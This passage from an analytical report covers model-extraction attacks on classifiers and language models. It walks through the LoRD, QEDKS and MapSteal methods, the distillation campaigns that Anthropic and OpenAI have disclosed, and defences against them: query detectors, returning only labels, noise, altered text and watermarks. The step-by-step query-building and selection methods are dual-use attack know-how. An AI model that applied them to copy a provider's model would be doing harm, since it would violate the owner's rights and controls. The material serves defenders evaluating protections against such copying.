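LoRD tries to save queries by getting more out of each answer. Liang, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *"Yes, My LoRD." Guiding Language Model Extraction with Locality Reinforced Distillation*, argue that ordinary training makes the substitute memorise the target's exact wording. Their method works roughly like this:

1. The substitute writes two answers of its own to a query that the target has already answered.
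2. After a training step, the copier checks how the probability of each of the two has changed.
3. The answer that gained more becomes the preferred one, y⁺, and the other becomes y⁻. If y⁺ doesn't pass set thresholds, the target's answer takes its place.
4. Further training makes y⁺ more likely relative to y⁻, and does the same for the target's own answer y*.

The quantity to minimise is

−ln[ P(y⁺) / P(y⁻) ] − clip( ln[ P(y*) / P(y⁻) ] ),

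where "clip" limits how much the target's answer can count. Suppose a training step raises the probability of one answer from 0.010 to 0.015 and lowers that of the other from 0.020 to 0.018. The first becomes y⁺ although it is still the less likely of the two, because training towards the target's answer moved the substitute in its direction. The copier can repeat this with new pairs without sending another query.

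Liang, Ye and colleagues write that LoRD "makes no improvements to query samples", so any saving in queries comes from training alone. By their theoretical estimate, ordinary training with a vocabulary of V tokens needs on the order of V^Q × V^R queries to cover every query of length Q and every response of length R, while LoRD needs V^Q times a constant. The formula doesn't help estimate realistic budgets, because V^Q is already 10⁵⁰ for ten-token queries and a vocabulary of 100,000, and a pretrained substitute doesn't need to see every possible text.

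The experiments are more informative because they include the untouched substitute, Llama3-8B. The target was GPT-3.5-turbo, an older version of ChatGPT. On questions about everyday physics (PIQA), 64 queries had these effects:

| | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Untouched substitute | 62.2 |
| Ordinary training | 76.0 |
| LoRD | 78.5 |
| Target | 82.8 |

Ordinary training on the same answers accounts for 13.8 of the 16.3 points that LoRD gained. The remaining 2.5 points are probably a real gain, since they are about 2.5 standard errors over five runs. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, LoRD's gain of 1.7 points over the untouched model was well within the spread between runs. Liang, Ye and colleagues found no statistical difference between LoRD and ordinary training on some tasks, such as summarising.

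With 16 queries, LoRD raised the substitute's BLEU-4 score, which measures word overlap with a reference translation, from 0.105 to 0.249 for Czech to English. Ordinary training raised it to 0.245. Sixteen sentences are too few to teach a model Czech, so the substitute probably learned only to return the translation in the expected form. When the substitute is a pretrained language model, much of the gain from a few dozen queries may likewise come from learning the form of the output.

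In the benchmark by Liu and colleagues, LoRD did worse than ordinary training on the same answers. The comparison may be unfair because they ran LoRD for only one round, while its developers used 512.

### QEDKS: building questions and choosing among them

*Query-Efficient Domain Knowledge Stealing Against Large Language Models* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes QEDKS, a method for copying a model's knowledge of a specialised field without a starting list of topics. QEDKS uses ordinary training and is designed to need fewer queries by using better questions.

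QEDKS begins with a few general prompts and extracts technical terms from the answers. For each term, it writes four questions, asking for the term's definition, its types, its function, and the larger whole it belongs to. In each round, it sends the question on which the substitute's answer has the highest perplexity. If the target's answer covers several topics, QEDKS splits it up and adds a follow-up question on each part. If the two models' answers differ too much in meaning, it asks the target to explain the error. Every so often, it also groups recent answers by topic and sends a question from the smallest group.

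Li, Yuan and colleagues copied GPT-4.1 with 500 question–answer pairs and compared QEDKS with two other methods on three medical and three financial tests. Their version of Model Leeching sent 500 questions taken from public datasets. EvoKD had the same questions but chose their order by the substitute's uncertainty. The substitutes and training settings were the same for all methods. Averaging the six accuracies gives:

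| Substitute | Untouched | EvoKD | Model Leeching | QEDKS | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 52.4 | 60.7 | 62.1 | 64.5 | 74.8 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 50.3 | 58.3 | 59.2 | 63.3 | 74.8 |

Training on answers to ordinary public questions produced most of the gain, about 10 points for Llama and 9 for Gemma. The questions that QEDKS built and chose added roughly 2 more points for Llama and 4 for Gemma. Ordering by uncertainty didn't help by itself, since EvoKD did worse than Model Leeching in 9 of 12 comparisons.

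Removing parts of QEDKS shows where its advantage comes from. The table gives accuracy on medical exam questions (MedQA) and on classifying statements about US monetary policy (FOMC), with Llama as the substitute:

| Version | MedQA | FOMC |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 62.0 | 54.0 |
| Without topic groups | 60.8 | 53.4 |
| Without follow-up questions | 59.1 | 52.2 |
| Without scheduling by the substitute's feedback | 58.9 | 53.9 |

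Scheduling queries by the substitute's feedback, the part of the method most similar to entropy selection, added 3.1 points on one test and 0.1 on the other. Asking follow-up questions based on the target's answers helped on both. The full method's results varied by about a point between runs, so the smaller differences mean little.

Li, Yuan and colleagues say that QEDKS passed both rivals' final results on MedQA with 30% of the budget. Its score at that point, 59.5%, is above Model Leeching's 58.1% but below the 60.5% that their own results table gives EvoKD. The query count is also unclear. The published algorithm sends one main question per round and sometimes a second to have an error explained. If the reported 500 queries are actually 500 rounds, the target could have received up to twice as many queries, plus those used to find the technical terms.

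### Choosing questions without the substitute

A later method, MapSteal, drops the feedback from the substitute. The target generates new questions along with each answer. For example, a question about treating appendicitis can lead to one about treating it in patients with a penicillin allergy. The copier uses a fixed rule to spread the budget across the starting topics and trains the substitute only at the end.

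*MapSteal* (Li, Zhang and Dong, 2026) gives a reason not to choose queries based on the substitute's mistakes. In an early test on medicine, a substitute got 179 questions wrong but answered 129 of them correctly when they were reworded. Most of the errors therefore came from the wording rather than a gap in the substitute's knowledge, so queries aimed at them would have taught it little.

MapSteal, QEDKS and EvoKD were tested with 500 question–answer pairs from GPT-4.1, on three sizes of substitute and six medical and cybersecurity tests. MapSteal had the highest average in 12 of the 18 combinations of substitute and test. EvoKD, which relies most on the substitute's feedback, left the substitute worse than before training in 10 of the 18. For example, it lowered the smallest substitute's accuracy on one cybersecurity test from 79.5% to 71.0%. QEDKS made the substitute worse in one combination,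 and MapSteal in none.

The number of queries had surprisingly little effect. The medium-sized substitute's average accuracy on the medical tests was 45.2% before training, 47.3% with 40 pairs and 48.9% with 500, so the first 40 pairs brought more than half of the improvement. Li, Zhang and Dong collected only one set of questions per configuration, so their error bars cover variation in training but not in which questions the target proposed.

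### The scale of disclosed campaigns

Providers have reported far larger budgets in real use. In February 2026, Anthropic alleged that three Chinese AI companies had collected over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 13 million to MiniMax. Even the smallest of these totals is 15 times the largest budget in the benchmark by Liu and colleagues.

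These are Anthropic's own figures, and they depend on its judgement of which traffic belonged to each company. Anthropic also competes with the three companies and cites the campaigns to argue for export controls on chips. Fortune (2026) reported the claims as Anthropic's allegation.

Collection on this scale has a different aim from copying a classifier. Someone copying a spam filter wants to reproduce one function and can measure how closely the copy matches it. According to Anthropic, the three companies were improving their own models and targeted particular skills, such as coding, using software tools and reasoning. Some prompts asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind a finished answer. The companies could train directly on this text, and one such answer can contain more training material than thousands of labels.

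Claude also did work that has no equivalent when the target is a classifier. Anthropic says that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against criteria so that the grades could serve as rewards for training another model. It adds that campaigns of this type may aim to generate tens of thousands of tasks for a model to practise on. In both cases, the new model learns from its own attempts and doesn't have to imitate Claude's answers, so a low similarity score wouldn't show that the collection had failed.

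The totals don't show how many queries are needed to copy Claude. Anthropic doesn't report how much the companies' models improved or how many exchanges they used in training. It also doesn't say whether earlier answers influenced later prompts, although it reports that MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic within 24 hours when a new Claude model came out. To measure this kind of exposure, a model's owner could pick one valuable skill, train a public model on a few hundred to a few thousand of the target's answers, and compare the public model's scores on that skill before and after training.

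## Detecting extraction and limiting what answers reveal

An owner who finds that a model is easy to copy can look for signs of copying in the incoming queries or reveal less in each answer. Both defences also affect honest customers, so the owner has to weigh the harm to customers against how much the defences hinder a copier.

### Detecting a copier from the queries

A detector of this kind analyzes only the inputs that an account sends. It has no information about how the sender uses the answers, so it checks the inputs for patterns that distinguish copying from ordinary use.

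PRADA, which Juuti and colleagues published in 2019, tests the distances between queries. For each new query, it finds the closest earlier query from the same account that received the same class, and records the distance. It assumes that under ordinary use these distances follow a bell curve, and it raises an alarm if they don't. The altered digits in the attack by Papernot and colleagues are easy to detect this way. If all 784 pixels of an image change by 0.1, the new image is √784 × 0.1 = 2.8 away from the old one. Many of the distances then cluster near 2.8 instead of forming a bell curve.

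SEAT, which Zhang, Chen and Wagner published in 2021, flags an account that sends too many pairs of similar images. It finds these pairs with a neural network trained to recognise an image and a slightly altered version of it as near-duplicates. The method of Truong and colleagues would produce such a pair with every gradient estimate, because it sends each image again after shifting it by 0.001. But a legitimate app that classifies video frames also sends many near-identical images.

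Another approach compares a batch of queries with ordinary traffic, using a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = average similarity within the batch + average similarity within ordinary traffic − 2 × average similarity between the two.

Suppose ordinary queries have an average similarity of 0.2 to one another. Another ordinary batch then scores about 0.2 + 0.2 − 0.4 = 0. A batch of medical queries might have an average similarity of 0.5 to one another and 0.2 to ordinary queries, so it scores 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.4 = 0.3. A high score shows that the batch is unusual, but it could come from someone copying the model or from a hospital using it normally.

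### What the detectors caught

Liu and colleagues tested all three detectors on text queries, in the same benchmark that compared six attacks on large language models. They turned every query into an embedding and grouped the queries into batches of 50. They set each detector's threshold using 16 batches of ordinary queries, then tested it on four more ordinary batches and on 20 batches from each of two attacks. SeqKD sends prompts drawn at random from a fixed pool, while QEDKS builds its questions from templates and follow-ups. The table shows how many batches each detector flagged:

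| Source of the queries | MMD | PRADA | SEAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| QEDKS | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| SeqKD | 0 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Ordinary use | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

MMD and SEAT caught every QEDKS batch, probably because its templates ask about the definition, types and function of one technical term after another. They missed almost all of the SeqKD traffic, which probably looked ordinary because most of its prompts came from real chatbot users. PRADA failed on both attacks, but its developers designed it for classifiers. It groups queries by the class the model returns, and a model that writes text returns no classes.

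The false-alarm results are weak evidence, because a detector that wrongly flags half of all ordinary batches would still have about a 6% chance of passing four in a row. The thresholds are also unreliable. Each is meant to exclude the most extreme 5% of ordinary batches, but it depends on the one or two most extreme of the 16 used to set it. Two of the benchmark's researchers, Liu and Dong, had also helped develop the MMD detector.

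These results suggest that adaptive selection from a pool of natural inputs would be harder to detect than generated queries, since each query could come from an ordinary user. But the benchmark didn't test this, because SeqKD's queries were random and QEDKS ran without its ranking by perplexity. An adaptive rule picks an unusual subset of the pool, so a batch can look odd even if every query in it looks normal. For example, entropy selection can fill a batch with near-copies of one confusing input, which SEAT might detect.

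An owner who has simulated an adaptive attack can run the detector on the queries recorded from that attack, on the random baseline's queries and on real customer traffic. Comparing the results would show whether the detector separates adaptive queries from the others, and it requires no new queries to the target.

### False alarms

Honest customers usually far outnumber copiers, so even a small error rate produces many wrongful flags. If a service has 100,000 honest accounts, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of them flags 1,000.

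Suppose the service also has 100 copiers and the detector catches 90 of them. Only 90 of the 1,090 flagged accounts, or 8%, are copiers. If the false-positive rate falls to 0.1%, the detector flags 100 honest accounts and the same 90 copiers, so 47% of the flagged accounts are copiers. Banning every flagged account would still remove more honest customers than copiers.

The error rate also needs to be measured per account, because a detector that tests every batch has many chances to flag an honest customer. With a 1% error rate per batch and independent errors, an honest customer who sends 20 batches has an 18% chance of being wrongly flagged at least once (1 − 0.99²⁰). In practice, the errors will fall mostly on customers with unusual work, such as the hospital in the example above.

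In a large campaign, each account may send too few queries to show a pattern. The 16 million exchanges that Anthropic disclosed in February averaged fewer than 700 per account. Providers therefore also look for links between accounts. In that case, Anthropic identified MiniMax from request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure, and compared the timing with MiniMax's public product plans.

### Labels instead of probabilities

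The simplest limit on answers is to return only the top class. In the experiments described earlier, this hurt copies of two image classifiers much more than copies of three text classifiers. It does nothing against Marich, which Karmakar and Basu designed to need only labels.

Returning only labels also hurts honest customers who use the probabilities. A clinic might accept a classifier's answer when its confidence is above 95% and send the other cases to a doctor. With labels alone, the clinic can't tell which cases to send.

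Rounding the probabilities to two decimal places leaves them precise enough for the clinic but hides most of the tiny changes that the gradient estimates of Truong and colleagues depend on. It would hinder someone who trains on answers to ordinary pool images much less, since 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016 become 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, which carry almost the same information.

### Noise and differential privacy

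An owner can also add random noise to the target's training or to its answers. Differential privacy is the standard way to measure how much this noise hides. A procedure is ε-differentially private if changing one person's record changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε. A smaller ε means stronger privacy but requires more noise.

Private training limits how much each example can influence the model's weights and adds noise to every update. This makes it hard to tell whether a particular record was in the training data. But private training doesn't hide what the model does, so a copier can still learn from the model's answers.

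Karmakar and Basu tested Marich against both kinds of noise. Private training lowered the copy's accuracy by 2.3 to 7.4 percentage points, while noise on the answers reduced it greatly only at strong settings. Private training usually makes the target less accurate too, so not all of the copy's loss counts as protection. If the target and the copy each lose five points, the owner has gained little against copying, though the training records are safer.

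A simple way of adding noise to labels shows why weak noise does so little. With k classes, the service returns the target's real answer with probability e^ε / (e^ε + k − 1), and otherwise picks one of the other classes at random. For a ten-class target that is right 95% of the time, an honest customer would see:

| ε | Chance of getting the target's real answer | Accuracy the customer sees |
|---|---|---|
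| 8 | 99.7% | 94.7% |
| 4 | 85.8% | 81.6% |
| 2 | 45.1% | 43.1% |
| 1 | 23.2% | 22.5% |

At ε = 4, about 1,400 of every 10,000 answers are deliberately wrong. At ε = 2, most are, and few customers would pay for the service. A copier can cope with that much noise better than a customer who needs each answer to be right, because the copier needs only the overall pattern. If the target puts 20 similar images in the same class, about nine of the noisy labels are still that class, while each of the other nine classes appears about once. A substitute trained on all 20 can learn the right class, and the copier can send more queries to make the pattern clearer.

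The owner should also store each noisy answer and return it again for the same input. If the service drew new noise every time, repeated queries would reveal the real answer.

Adding noise that changes the probabilities but never the top class does not affect customers who use only the label. But the copier still gets every label, so at best the noise limits the copier to label-only access.

Another option is to change answers only for low-confidence inputs. In the experiment by Shafran and colleagues, this stopped unrelated queries from helping the copier. However, honest users also send difficult inputs, and a wrong answer to a borderline medical scan could do more harm than a wrong answer to an easy one.

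The owner could also change answers only for suspected copiers, as the US agencies NSA, FBI and CISA recommend, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. Most customers would still get unaltered answers, but false alarms would be more serious. A customer wrongly given worse answers may never find out, and so may not complain as a banned customer could.

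### Altered text

For models that write text, the owner can change the wording so that it still serves the reader but teaches a copy less. Liu and colleagues tested three methods. ADS steers the choice of words using calculations on a stand-in model of what would disrupt a copy's training. DOGe retrains the part of the model that scores the next token. Trace Rewriting has a language model rewrite the whole answer before the service sends it. The copies' accuracy changed as follows, in percentage points, compared with copies trained on unaltered answers:

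| Attack | ADS | DOGe | Trace Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | −0.8 | −1.1 | −0.3 |
| SODA | +0.6 | −0.2 | −0.6 |
| QEDKS | −3.5 | +0.4 | −0.8 |

Only one change is larger than 1.1 points. ADS also reduced the similarity between the QEDKS copy's answers and the target's from 0.142 to −0.074, so it probably disrupted that attack.

The small changes for SeqKD and SODA don't show that the defences fail. As described earlier, those copies seem to have learned almost nothing from the unaltered answers, which would leave a defence little to remove. A better test would start with an attack that clearly improves the copy.

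The benchmark scores the copies and not the altered answers, so an owner would have to check separately whether customers get worse text.

### Marks meant to survive in a copy

A hidden mark in a model's answers could help its owner prove copying afterwards, though it doesn't prevent it. In one method, called Radioactivity, a secret key and the preceding tokens determine a favoured quarter of the vocabulary at each step. The model then adds 2 to the score of every favoured token, which multiplies their combined odds by e² ≈ 7.4, so a total probability of 25% becomes 71%. The owner hopes that a model trained on this text will pick up a slight preference for the same tokens.

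To check a suspected copy, the owner counts the favoured tokens in its text. In 1,000 tokens of unmarked text, about 250 should be favoured, with a standard deviation of 13.7. A count of 280 is 2.2 standard deviations above that, and a count at least that high would occur by chance about 1.4% of the time. This probability is the p-value, and a small p-value is meant to be evidence of copying.

Liu and colleagues ran this check on copies trained on marked answers and on copies trained on unmarked ones:

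| Attack | p-value, unmarked answers | p-value, marked answers |
|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 0.355 | 0.324 |
| SODA | 0.028 | 0.177 |
| QEDKS | 0.000000026 | 0.000000025 |

The QEDKS copy that had never seen a marked answer produced a p-value of 26 in a billion. An owner who relied on this p-value would be almost certain that the copy had learned from marked answers. The calculation treats tokens as independent, and a copy that reuses set phrases would violate that assumption, which may explain the result. An owner should therefore run the same check on models that can't have learned from the marked text before accusing anyone.

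Two other marks, ADFP and GINSEW, did no better. No copy showed any sign of the ADFP mark. GINSEW's score rose for the QEDKS copy trained on marked answers, but only to about the level of the SeqKD copy trained on unmarked ones. These copies had trained on just 1,000 answers, so the marks might show up more clearly after longer training.

DuFFin needs no mark. It scores a suspect by how often its answers match the target's on the multiple-choice questions mentioned earlier, where the public Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored higher than every copy. DuFFin gives a randomly chosen copy a higher score than a randomly chosen unrelated model only 17% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The public models had an advantage because some came from the same developer as the target and, unlike the substitute, had been trained to follow instructions. A real owner would face the same problem, since two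 models can answer alike without one being a copy of the other.

### What providers report

Providers of large language models have recently focused on protecting their models' reasoning, the steps a model writes before its final answer. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 12, 2026) gives "early evidence" that new measures reduced the data harvested from Claude by around 90% to 99%.

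According to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, Anthropic restricts how reasoning can move between accounts, blocks suspected extraction attempts with a two-stage classifier, and limits or bans persistent abusers. Anthropic says the system's false-positive rate is less than 0.1%. If that rate applies to individual requests, a customer who sends a million legitimate requests could have up to 1,000 blocked.

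The protections affect honest customers in other ways too. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* reports that Anthropic has charged for some blocked requests since September 24, and that several developers have had to change their software to fit the new restrictions. Anthropic says that it turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic, and that it doesn't know how long the protections will hold.

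Anthropic measured the reported 90% to 99% reduction itself, on its own platform, without an independent audit, as KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* points out. A provider can count only the extraction it detects. Suppose copiers used to collect 100 units of data, all detected, and now collect 25, of which the provider detects 5. The provider would report a 95% reduction when the real one was 75%.

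The figure also covers only reasoning tokens, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, so it doesn't show how much copiers can still learn from final answers. A copy's quality falls much more slowly than the amount of data used to train it. On Microsoft's face service, using 94% fewer queries lowered agreement by only 12.5 points. Copying a language model is a different task, but copiers often learn the most from the first few answers there too.

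OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on September 30, 2026, describes an attempt in July to extract its models' hidden reasoning. OpenAI counted 16,000 suspicious requests from more than 4,000 users over two days, or about four per user, and later linked the activity to a cluster of over 15,000 users. It says it had fully disrupted the campaign by July 28. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*, the company banned or restricted fraudulent accounts, strengthened technical controls and worked with partners.

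OpenAI attributes a core part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot AI, but says it is unclear whether a single actor was behind all of it. OpenAI also gives no success rate, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, so its account doesn't show how much reasoning the campaign obtained or how much the response prevented. Moonshot had denied in July making its Kimi K3 model by copying another. Earlier in September, China's Ministry of Commerce had rejected similar US allegations as lacking factual and legal grounds.

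### Testing a defence before using it

An owner who has saved the target model's answers to a whole query pool can test several defences without querying the model again. The owner can remove the probabilities, round them or add noise to them in the saved file, then rerun the simulated attack with both random and adaptive query selection. To see what honest customers would lose, the owner can make the same changes to the model's answers on a normal test set.

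Another useful measure of a defence is how many extra queries the copier needs to make up for it. In the ActiveThief experiments, copies made with 10,000 queries and full probabilities were about as good as label-only copies made with 30,000, so hiding the probabilities roughly tripled the queries needed. At Amazon's price of $0.001 per image, that raises the copier's bill from $10 to $30.

In the MeaeQ experiments, 536 sentences were enough to copy a text classifier. Even if a defence raised that number tenfold, the queries would still cost little. A cap on queries wouldn't help either, because a limit low enough to stop the copier would also stop a shop from analysing 10,000 customer comments. The owner of such a model may do better to give access only to customers whose identity and purpose they know.
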